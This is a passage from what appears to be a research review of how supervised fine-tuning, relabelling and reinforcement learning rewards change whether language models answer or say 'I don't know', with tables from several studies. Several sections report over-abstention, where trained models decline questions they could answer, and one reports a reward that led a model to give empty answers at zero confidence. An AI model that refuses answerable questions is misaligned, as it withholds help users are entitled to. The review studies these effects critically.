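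These results show that training on new facts makes a model less reliable, but they only partly confirm Schulman's account. He predicted that the model would learn to answer without knowing, whereas Gekhman and colleagues measured errors on questions that the model used to get right. They count these errors as hallucinations whether the model has forgotten the fact or still has it and fails to use it. Their best evidence for a learned habit of guessing is that accuracy also fell on seven types of question that weren't in the training data, such as who founded a company. But it fell by at most 6 points on those types, compared with 14 on the types in the training data, and ordinary forgetting could also affect both. Zucchet and colleagues' small models also lost old facts when they trained on facts about new people.

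Other studies also found harm. Gekhman and colleagues cite Ghosal and colleagues (2024), who found that models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones, and Ren and colleagues (2024), who got similar results with multiple-choice questions and shorter training. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study by Sun and colleagues that suggests a possible mechanism. After a model learned a new fact, the words of the answer became more probable even in unrelated contexts, which would produce wrong answers even if the model had no general habit of guessing. The paper also cautions that earlier studies mostly used short factual questions and mixed several kinds of knowledge in training.

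The size of the harm in real assistants is uncertain. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, and the harm appeared only after more passes than developers usually make through their SFT data.

### The reply attached to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to testing Schulman's prediction, because they examined what a model replies when it doesn't know. They start from the observation that a model can't easily learn the right response to each unfamiliar example, but can still lower its loss by learning what such responses look like in general. It does this by making one "blind guess" for all of them:

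$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s<sub>i</sub> is the response in each, and 𝓛 is the loss. With the ordinary SFT loss, the best blind guess matches the mix of responses in those examples. If the response is "I don't know" in 70 of 100 unfamiliar examples and a different date in each of the other 30, the best guess assigns 70% probability to "I don't know" and 1% to each date. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess on any unfamiliar question.

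One experiment tested the prediction by training Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta, on MMLU questions with the answers A to D. In the training data, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across all four letters, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. On new questions, the model favoured the right letter when the question was familiar. As questions became less familiar, its probabilities moved towards half B and half C. A second model, trained on unfamiliar questions with all four letters equally common, moved towards a quarter for each.

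They then trained three models on TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they sampled 12 answers from the base model and counted the wrong ones. The first model trained on the right answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and it said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third trained on just as many "I don't know" examples, but the researchers assigned them without regard to familiarity, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often.

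The two models that trained on "I don't know" had the same pretraining and saw the phrase equally often, but only one learned to use it selectively. This is strong evidence that pretraining had not supplied a robust habit of declining when unsure. If it had, the other model should have stayed somewhat selective despite its badly placed labels.

The results from models trained only on answers support the same conclusion. Gekhman and colleagues' model, fine-tuned on answers alone, answered every test question, including the third that were unknown to it. On the inheritance view, it should have declined some of them, even though no fine-tuning example did. Admittedly, thousands of short answers teach a model quite firmly that it must answer, and an assistant's training data are more varied. But a few thousand examples were enough to suppress any habit of declining these base models had.

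Kang and colleagues' results also suggest that the base model already distinguished familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Otherwise the model trained on well-placed labels couldn't have applied them to new questions. The experiment doesn't show whether that distinction reflected what the model knew or only how obscure the question was.

### Relabelling with the model's own errors

Several teams have built training sets whose labels depend on what the model knows. They sample the model's answers to a large set of questions with known answers and grade them. They keep the correct answer for questions the model does well on, replace it with "I don't know" or something similar for those it does badly on, and fine-tune the model on the result. Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced this method as *R-Tuning* (2023), and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025)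 describes it as broadly adopted.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to three base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, in a single pass through the data. The tuned models chose which questions to answer, and they were right on those far more often than models that answered everything. The original base models also did well on the questions the tuned models chose. So the tuned models had mostly chosen questions that pretraining had already equipped them to answer, and fine-tuning had taught them which ones to decline. The improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was greater in the larger models.

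The recipe requires a cut-off for how often the model must be right before a question counts as known. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) built a dataset from TriviaQA and by default set this threshold at 1.0, meaning every sampled answer had to be right. A question that the model gets right nine times out of ten therefore goes into the training data with "I don't know" as its answer. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, declining at 90% makes sense only if the penalty for an error is more than 9 points, so a model that learned this perfectly would abstain far too often for most purposes. *Alignment for Honesty*, by Yuqing Yang, Ethan Chern and colleagues (2024), took a similar approach to training but scored over-abstention separately, by counting the questions that a model could answer before the training but declined afterwards.

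An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows how large this downside can be. In the training set where the model didn't know the answers to half the questions, they replaced those answers with "I don't know". The table gives the results as percentages of all test questions, calculated from the published accuracy and response rates.

| Training response for unknown questions | At peak accuracy: right, wrong, declined | After 50 passes: right, wrong, declined |
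|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43, 57, 0 | 39, 61, 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36, 22, 41 | 34, 21, 44 |

At the peak, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about 7 right ones. This improves the total score if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.2. If the model's other answers stayed the same, it would have got about 16% of the declined questions right, compared with 43% of all questions, so its choice of what to decline was far from random.

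Relabelling also prevented most of the damage from long training. Accuracy on the questions that the model chose to answer was 61.8% both at the peak and after 50 passes. Kang and colleagues' account suggests that this is because the model has to memorise a thousand unfamiliar answers one by one, but can learn a single reply for all the questions relabelled "I don't know".

Evidence is mixed on whether the skill carries over to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained on several tasks together and concluded that declining is a general skill that transfers to other datasets. But Feng, Shi and colleagues, in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024), reported that abstention learned through instruction tuning generalises poorly across subjects and models. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task, and a similar problem may explain part of the disagreement.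 A model with this problem might still be more likely to decline the harder questions in a new subject, but it could easily decline almost all questions or almost none.

Labels can also become wrong when a model is given the ability to search for documents, because it may then be able to answer questions that it couldn't answer alone. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* therefore adapts the method by choosing each label based on what the model can answer with the retrieved text in its prompt.

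Meta used a form of the recipe, which it calls knowledge probing, for Llama 3. According to its 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the developers took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each. They sampled Llama's answers, then had Llama grade them for informativeness and for correctness against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, they had Llama write a refusal, which they added to the training data. Gekhman and colleagues say this applies the finding that fine-tuning examples should match what the model learned in pretraining.

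The questions come from the pretraining text, so Llama was trained on every one of these facts, and the probe identifies those it did not retain. At least some of Llama 3's "I don't know" answers therefore come from deliberate post-training on its own errors. This training may have contributed to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's lead over Tülu 3 8B on AbstentionBench, though the two models' post-training differed in many other ways.

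### How many examples it takes

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) graded a model's answers as right or wrong and fine-tuned the model to predict the grades. About a thousand graded examples were enough to produce better estimates of what the model knows than methods without such training. Post-training would presumably need many more examples if it had to build these estimates from nothing.

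A thousand right-or-wrong labels contain at most a thousand bits of information. That is too little to specify which facts from its pretraining text a network has retained, so most of what the network uses to estimate whether an answer is right must already be in it. This favours the intermediate view over the view that post-training creates the signal. However, good performance required changing the network's internal features with LoRA, not just training a classifier to read them, so the estimate was not ready to use beforehand. Predicting whether an answer is right is also a different task from declining to answer.

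The small number of examples needed is also weak evidence that the model relies on its own knowledge, since a thousand labels would be enough to teach it that models usually get exact dates and obscure people wrong. Kapoor and colleagues found that many models could estimate the uncertainty of other models' answers as well as their own, which suggests that much of what they learn is how hard questions are in general.

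Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also produce a competent assistant. Chunting Zhou and colleagues (2023) created LIMA by fine-tuning a pretrained model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They argued that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches style and format. If they are right, abstention might be part of the format that fine-tuning teaches.

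Gekhman and colleagues trained one copy of a model on facts that it always got right, and another on facts that it got right with only some of the ten prompts. On new questions of the second kind, the first copy got 60.1% right and the second 69.9%. Both did equally well on the easiest questions. The training examples therefore affected how well the model used its less reliable knowledge. A developer who trained only on the safest facts, to avoid teaching the model to guess, could end up with an assistant that gets more questions wrong.

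### Own knowledge or general difficulty

Language models mostly fail on the same questions, so ordinary tests can't easily distinguish a model's knowledge of its own abilities from a general estimate of difficulty. Suppose that two models differ on only 10 of 100 questions, which one can answer and the other can't. If one model is trained on labels for what the other can answer, only 10 of the labels are wrong for it. It can then score up to 90% at predicting which questions it can answer, without any information about itself. Only those 10 questions can show whether it has learned anything about its own knowledge.

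The experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues show that well-placed labels can make a model abstain selectively, but their main comparisons don't isolate such questions. Moon's swap of confidence ratings and Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models came closer to isolating them, but the results showed only limited signs of self-knowledge.

This weakens Schulman's argument in practice but doesn't refute it. Labels from a different model, or from a person who knows what models find hard, may teach abstention nearly as well as labels from the model itself. They would fail on questions where models differ in what they know, and those questions matter most when a developer copies examples from a much larger model.

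### Tracing abstention to particular examples

The experiments so far used training sets made up almost entirely of factual questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, instead looked for the examples that affect abstention in a realistic mixture. They fine-tuned four base models on 64,000 examples from the SFT data for OLMo 2, which derive from Tülu 3's. To rank the examples, they used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

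$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The function f measures abstention as the average log-probability of abstaining replies to 300 questions, most of which had a false premise or no known answer. The gradient ∇f is the direction of change in the network's weights that raises f fastest, and ∇L(z) is the same for the loss on example z. H describes how the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. A positive I(z) means that giving example z more weight in training should make the model abstain more.

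In one of the top-ranked examples, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explains that she is a fictional character. In one of the bottom-ranked examples, the user asks whether "Aquaria's Luxaeterna and Shambala" are similar music "or not something you know". The response compares their atmosphere and themes without expressing any doubt.

Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking, 2.5% of the data. They retrained each model from the start after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their responses as either abstentions or promises to comply.

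Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Rewriting them as abstentions raised abstention in all four models, and rewriting them as compliant responses lowered it. The table gives recall after rewriting with abstentions, with precision (the share of a model's abstentions that were on questions calling for one) in brackets. All figures are percentages.

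| Base model | No change | 1,600 random examples | Top-ranked examples | Bottom-ranked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35 (66) | 39 (66) | 43 (63) | 49 (62) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48 (75) | 48 (67) | 56 (69) | 63 (64) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42 (73) | 47 (72) | 63 (66) | 49 (72) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47 (77) | 50 (73) | 60 (71) | 63 (68) |

Putting abstentions in 1,600 random places raised recall by at most about 5 points, while putting them in well-chosen places raised it by up to 21. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that it matters which questions are answered with "I don't know", and extends it to a mixture in which most examples are unrelated to abstention.

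In Luo and colleagues' experiment, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples made OLMo 2 7B abstain more often but hardly better at judging when to abstain. The published recall, precision and accuracy imply that about 45% of the test questions called for abstention. On that basis, abstention on the other questions rose from about 11% to 24%, while recall rose from 47% to 63% and the share of correct decisions stayed at 70%. Luo and colleagues call the increase in over-abstention minor, but these figures suggest it was not.

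The deletion result is harder to interpret. Removing the 1,600 top-ranked examples did not reduce abstention, as it should have if abstention depended on a small group of examples. The remaining 62,400 examples may have taught much the same thing, or the base models may have learned some of the behaviour in pretraining. Influence functions may also be poor at predicting the effect of removing examples, as other studies of language models have found. Training a model without any abstaining examples and comparing it with the base model would separate these explanations better.

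The effects also depended on the type of question. Rewriting raised abstention most on questions with no known answer or a false premise, the types used to rank the examples. On problems with missing information, the chosen examples often did worse than random ones. The model seems to have learned to decline certain kinds of question rather than to check whether it could support an answer, which should have improved its results on these problems too.

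Rankings from the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, also worked for choosing effective examples to rewrite for the other three, even though the models had different pretraining. One would expect this for questions that no model can answer, because the right label is the same for all of them. Luo and colleagues didn't try the method on questions that only some of their models could answer, for which the right label should differ between models according to Schulman's argument.

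## Experiments with preferences and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer has to find out which questions a model can answer correctly before deciding which training examples should have "I don't know" as the answer. Reinforcement learning partly automates this step, because the model generates its own replies and the reward depends on whether they are correct. Two models trained on the same questions can therefore learn to abstain on different ones.

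### How a reward changes abstention

Suppose a model is asked who received the 2010 award. Half the time it gives a name, which has a 30% chance of being right, and the other half it says "I don't know". One common training method samples a group of replies to the same question, then makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A group of 20 replies would contain, on average, 3 right names, 7 wrong names and 10 abstentions.

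Suppose a model is 30% sure of a name and abstains half the time. If a right name earns 1 point and everything else earns nothing, answers average 0.3 and abstentions score 0. The average reply scores 0.15, so answers are above average and the model learns to guess more. If a wrong name instead loses 1 point, answers average −0.4 and abstentions still score 0. The average reply now scores −0.2, so abstentions are above average and the model learns to abstain more, even though it is still 30% sure of its answer.

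With enough repetition, the reward will also teach the model the right name, but that doesn't help on new questions. Abstention can carry over to new questions if something in the network distinguishes those that resemble this one. The earlier model had a 90% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 30% chance on 40. If nothing in the network separated the two groups, the model would learn to answer everything, because answering would earn an average of 0.32 points per question even with the penalty. Learning to abstain on only the 40 requires a signal that differs between the groups, whether the network already has it or develops it during training.

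Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model samples during training. If it never samples "I don't know", that reply can't be rewarded, so pretraining, SFT or the prompt first has to make the model say it some of the time.

### Reward models that prefer confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the reward models that stand in for human raters in RLHF give higher scores to confident responses. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts each paired with a better and a worse response, and added a line to each response stating a random confidence from 0 to 10.

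When two copies of a response differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the copy with a score of 7 to 10 higher than the one with 0 to 3, even when the response was the worse one of its original pair. When the better response had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score, the reward models rated the worse one higher much more often than they did without the scores. A DPO-trained model, whose own probabilities can serve as rewards, had the same bias.

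It isn't clear where the bias comes from. Preference datasets rarely include stated confidence, so the reward models must have generalised from something else. Raters may prefer responses that sound sure, or the models may treat a high confidence score as a good mark. This test used reward models rather than human raters. It also didn't include "I don't know" as a response, so it shows a bias against stated doubt but not directly against abstention.

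The researchers then trained assistants with PPO, the algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, starting from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models that had already been through SFT. They say ordinary PPO harms calibration, but the results for Llama are less clear. When Llama answered directly, PPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence on four of six test sets, partly because its accuracy rose. Its average ECE across all six fell from 0.43 to 0.41.

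The harm is easier to see in a version whose training prompts sometimes asked for a confidence score, which let the biased reward directly affect that score. Its average ECE was 0.46, and its AUROC fell to 0.51, compared with 0.55 after ordinary PPO. Its stated confidence was therefore almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. PPO-M gives the reward model extra training so that it prefers high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the score is calculated:

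$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the reward model's score for the response with the confidence removed, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 point above average gains another 0.8 points if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. A response that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8 points at 90% confidence and gains 0.8 at 10%.

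For Llama, PPO-M lowered the average ECE to 0.37 and PPO-C lowered it to 0.33, while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary PPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.12 with PPO-M and 0.05 with PPO-C. But the average AUROC stayed between 0.54 and 0.56, so the corrections mostly lowered confidence to a more suitable level without making it better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

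The form of the rewards may partly explain this. PPO-C's bonus increases linearly with s, so a model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% confidence when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. It never earns more by stating 70% when its confidence is 70%. Both methods also use the quality of a response, as judged by people or the reward model, as a substitute for correctness.

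### Four training methods on the same models

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with three ways of training on preferences: DPO, SimPO and ORPO. SimPO is similar to DPO but doesn't need the starting model as a reference. ORPO adds a penalty for the rejected response to the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred one.

The researchers applied each method to three models that take images as well as text, using 10,000 training examples. They tested the resulting models on 900 questions that can't be answered from the accompanying image, including questions with false premises, vague references and no objective answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model declined without an instruction to do so. The figures in brackets are the highest percentage of replies, with or without an instruction, that used refusal language but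 also attempted an answer.

| Training | InternVL3 2B | InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 (1.8) | 26.6 (2.4) | 34.7 (5.3) |
| SFT | 87.7 (30.8) | 90.3 (22.8) | 94.9 (17.7) |
| ORPO | 83.9 (33.2) | 87.3 (13.4) | 94.2 (22.3) |
| DPO | 40.4 (6.3) | 31.1 (2.1) | 88.7 (24.1) |
| SimPO | 20.0 (2.8) | 27.7 (3.2) | 38.9 (7.9) |

SFT and ORPO had similar effects, probably because both train the model to reproduce the text of a refusal. DPO made Qwen decline almost as often as SFT did, but it barely changed the larger InternVL model. So DPO's effect on abstention can vary between models, even with the same examples.

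The mixed replies suggest that the models sometimes learned the wording of a refusal without learning to withhold an answer. Kazei saw something similar when steering made Qwen3 begin with refusal words and then answer anyway.

Prompting also had much of the same effect as training. When Suresh and colleagues told the untrained models to decline if the image gave too little evidence, refusal rose to 40.9%, 65.4% and 65.0%. These rates were higher than SimPO's without the instruction in all three models, and more than double DPO's for the larger InternVL.

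None of the trained models declined a request to describe an image, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything. But describing a visible scene is very different from answering a hard question about it, and models are most likely to over-abstain on hard questions. The information the models lacked was also absent from the picture, rather than from what they had learned. The study therefore compares how strongly the methods change a policy, but provides little evidence about whether they use a model's estimate of its own knowledge.

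### Rewarding only correct answers

Reinforcement learning can discourage abstention even when the reward comes from a program that checks answers and doesn't favor confident prose. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained two base models (Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B) and two assistants (Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but the program rewarded only correct solutions.

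Refusal on unanswerable questions fell in all four models. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of a set of faulty word problems before training and 8% after. The other three declined 1% or less of the same set after training. These drops are much larger than the one or two points Kirichenko and colleagues measured after Tülu 3's RLVR stage, which also trained on other kinds of task.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini created by, for example, removing a necessary fact. The models earned the point on these only by answering "I don't know." Refusal rates on the faulty word problems rose to between 79% and 85% in three of the models. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by less than 5 points, but by up to 10 on one set of 40 competition problems.

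The small mathematics model barely changed, declining only 4% of the faulty problems. When 30% of its training problems were unanswerable, it also learned to decline, probably because it rarely produced "I don't know" at first and needed more chances for that reply to earn a point. The two instruction-tuned models learned to decline within about 50 training steps, while the 7B base model took 100 to 150. Earlier assistant training seems to make abstention easier to reinforce, though models can learn to abstain without it.

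Under this reward, not knowing the answer is different from being asked a faulty question. Suppose the model gives a probability u to the question being unanswerable and a probability p to its best answer being right. The expected reward is u for saying "I don't know" and p for answering, so the model should decline only if u is greater than p. The question about the 2010 award is plainly answerable, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would be the better choice. The model could still learn to abstain out of ignorance in some cases. If it can't make progress on a very hard mathematics problem, it may not be able to rule out that the problem is faulty, and then it should decline.

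Shi and colleagues say the trained models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because the models also refused more often on SelfAware, a set of factual questions with no known answer. The refusal rate rose from 1% to 94% for the 7B base model and from 9% to 99% for its instruction-tuned version. But the researchers didn't also test answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to decline anything that wasn't mathematics would have scored just as well.

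Some of the labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes had failed to make the problem properly unanswerable. Some of the training therefore rewarded the models for declining problems they could have solved.

### Adding a reward for abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on ordinary factual questions, which are closer to the award example. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1. For comparison, it also trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer.

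The experiments started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The table shows the percentages of questions the models answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined without retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of questions. The declined percentage is 100 minus the published right and wrong percentages. Supervised relabelling here counted a training question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong.

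| Training | Llama: right, wrong, declined | Qwen: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32, 53, 15 | 23, 61, 16 |
| Supervised relabelling | 20, 34, 47 | 10, 11, 79 |
| Abstaining scored as an error | 37, 63, 0 | 29, 71, 1 |
| TruthRL reward | 31, 21, 49 | 19, 13, 69 |

Both models almost stopped declining questions when trained without a separate reward for abstaining, and declined more often than before when trained with it. With that reward, Llama declined about 34 more questions per 100 than before training. It gave about 33 fewer wrong answers and only 1 fewer right answer, so nearly all of the extra abstentions replaced errors. Compared with Llama trained without the reward, it gave about 43 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones.

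The policy was still imperfect. Under this reward, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, the trained Llama got 8% right and 16% wrong, which is a lower score than it would have received for declining every question.

Reinforcement learning kept more right answers than supervised relabelling. Llama declined about as often after either, but it got 31% right with the TruthRL reward and 20% after relabelling. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards each sampled reply according to its result, whereas relabelling uses a single rule to set fixed targets and trains the model to copy them. Ordinary SFT on correct answers also lowered Llama's accuracy, to 25%, so relabelling may have made the model worse at using its knowledge, as well as changing when it declines.

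In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) again used questions with something missing or wrong, but also rewarded the model for explaining the problem. They first did SFT on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, using about 4,600 examples with reasoning by DeepSeek-V3, another company's model. They then did reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On unanswerable problems, the model earned 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model accepted its explanation of what was missing. On answerable problems, it earned 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong answer, and lost 1 point for "I don't know". It earned a separate point for correct formatting.

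| Version of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Answerable questions: right, wrong, declined (%) | Unanswerable questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49, 32, 19 | 9 |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 50, 26, 23 | 59 |
| After SFT | 55, 27, 17 | 52 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 57, 22, 20 | 68 |
| Same, with no penalty for declining answerable questions | 46, 18, 36 | 82 |
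| Trained without unanswerable questions | 68, 32, 1 | 4 |

The full method improved both accuracy and abstention. However, putting five examples in the original model's prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the same rise in abstention without any training. The original model could therefore identify many of these faulty questions but did not usually decline to answer them.

Removing the penalty made the model abstain too often. "I don't know" then scored the same as a wrong answer on answerable questions and could score a full point on unanswerable ones, so declining was the better choice whenever there was any doubt about which kind a question was. When Liang and colleagues doubled the penalty from 0.5 to 1 point, refusal rose on unanswerable questions and fell on answerable ones. A shift in a single threshold would have moved both rates in the same direction. The result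 may just reflect variation between training runs.

SFT mattered more for explaining than for declining. A version that skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning declined 65% of the unanswerable questions but gave an acceptable explanation for only 8.5% of them, compared with 55% for the full method. "I don't know" is a short, fixed reply that a model can give by chance or because the prompt suggests it, but the model rarely produced a correct explanation, so reinforcement learning had few to reward.

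*Abstain-R1* doesn't teach a model to admit gaps in its knowledge, although its subtitle refers to calibrated abstention. On a question that clearly has an answer, the model loses a point for saying it doesn't know and loses nothing for a wrong answer. The reward therefore favours a guess about the 2010 award even more strongly than a reward based only on accuracy does.

*TruthRL* and *Abstain-R1* also fix the penalty for an error in advance, so the model learns a single threshold for when to answer. A user who needs a stricter threshold would have to state it in the prompt, but doing so had little effect on the open models that Moon tested.

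### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that states an honest probability lets each user choose a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to measure how far a stated probability was from what happened.

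If an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model reports 30% confidence, a right answer scores 0.51 and a wrong one −0.09, for an average of 0.09. If the model reports 90%, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81, for an average of −0.27. If it reports 0%, it scores 0 either way. Reporting the actual chance of being right gives the highest average score, whatever that chance is. For an answer with a chance p of being right, that average is p², so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

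The second property is easy to lose. When the researchers rewarded a model for calibration alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. The model was perfectly calibrated but never correct, much like one that says "I don't know" to everything.

Another standard score, the logarithmic score, can cause the same collapse even when combined with a point for a right answer. A model that is 30% sure and reports that confidence would average −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. A real attempt scores better only when the model is more than about 65% sure. In a small game where the model predicted the next draw from a few previous ones, training with this score made it give an invalid answer nearly every time. With the Brier score, it got 34% right and was well calibrated. The logarithmic version didn't collapse on real questions, so the incentive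 doesn't always take effect.

The main experiment started from the base model Qwen2.5 7B and used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table compares the results on HotpotQA with averages over six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

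| Model and measure of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Other questions: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 40%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers, stated | 63%, 0.37, 0.50 | 54%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| Rewarded for right answers, token probability | 63%, 0.36, 0.72 | 54%, 0.42, 0.60 |
| Brier score included, stated | 62%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56%, 0.21, 0.68 |

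Ordinary RLVR produced a model that output near-certain confidence for almost every answer. Adding the Brier score to the reward corrected this with little or no loss of accuracy. Part of the improvement carried over to new subjects, though the average ECE there was still poor, at 0.21. The same reward also improved calibration in OLMo 2 7B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, but their AUROC on HotpotQA reached only 0.58.

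Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of half a point for abstaining. When that model was later told never to abstain, its stated confidence was less accurate (an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA) than that of the model trained with the Brier score. They point out that such a reward teaches the model only whether its confidence is above or below 50%. It may also stop the model from attempting hard questions that it could learn to answer. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method, keeps the reward that combines correctness with the Brier score, but also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

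### A better estimate or a different threshold

We can't tell whether a model's estimate has improved just from a change in how often it abstains. In the 100-question example, a threshold of 50% gives 54 right answers, 6 wrong and 40 abstentions. If the model lowered its threshold just enough to answer 6 more questions, chosen at random from the 40, we would expect about 56 right, 10 wrong and 34 abstentions. Suppose that after reinforcement learning it also abstains on 34 but gets 60 right and only 6 wrong. Moving the threshold couldn't produce that result. Either the estimate has improved or the model has learned more answers. Asking it all 100 questions without the option to decline would help separate these explanations.

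By this standard, the results of *TruthRL* are ambiguous. Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model getting better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. But even before this training, the same Llama assistant made fewer errors, gave more right answers and abstained more when the researchers took the most common of several sampled replies than when it gave a single reply. Some information about what the model knew was therefore already present in how its replies varied, and the reward may mainly have taught it to use that information in a single reply. Researchers could test this by using agreement between the original model's samples to decline the same share of questions as the trained model, then comparing the two models' errors.

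The Brier experiment does measure ranking, and the AUROC of stated confidence on HotpotQA rose from 0.54 in the base model to 0.69. The third row of the table suggests that the Brier score taught the model to report information it already had, rather than giving it a new sense of what it knows. The model rewarded only for right answers gave its correct answers higher token probabilities than its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72, even though its stated confidence was useless. The base model may also have had a good estimate that it couldn't state, since Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in the direct answers of Qwen2.5 base models.

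The results on new subjects make it more plausible that the model learned something from training. On those subjects, the Brier-trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the RLVR model's token probabilities. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right reached only 0.58. Training may have improved the estimate, or it may have taught the model to use existing information that token probabilities miss. One pass through the training questions, with 32 replies to each, provides about 640,000 graded replies, far more than the thousand labels in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment. We therefore can't argue here that the estimate was inherited from pretraining because there was so little data to learn it from.

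A stronger test would apply one measure, such as P(True) or agreement between sampled answers, to the same base model before and after reinforcement learning, on subjects the training didn't cover. If the measure's AUROC stayed the same while abstention improved, the reward would have changed only the policy. Among Moon's checkpoints, which had all been through SFT, only Olmo 3 showed a clear improvement in P(True)'s ranking after RLVR.

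Tests of transfer also need answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* tested its model on Abstain-QA, a benchmark that includes such questions and wasn't used in training. The model declined 40% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30% for the original model, and 17% of the answerable ones, up from 15%. The skill transferred, but the 10-point gain was far smaller than the 59-point gain on the researchers' own test, whose questions came mostly from the same datasets as the SFT examples.

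## How released assistants differ

Developers train large assistants on much of the same public web text. If that text mostly determined when a model says "I don't know", assistants with similar knowledge should abstain about equally often. Comparing released assistants gives only a rough, observational check of this, because two assistants that abstain at different rates usually differ in other ways too.

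### Measuring errors and abstentions

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right, and the abstention rate is the share it declines. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, also reports a hallucination rate, which leaves out the questions the model got right and measures how often it answered the rest wrongly. If i answers are wrong, p are partly right and the model declines a questions, the rate is

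$$h = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

In the earlier 100-question example, the model that always answers has a hallucination rate of 100% (34 out of 34), while the one that declines when its confidence is below 50% has a rate of 13% (6 out of 46).

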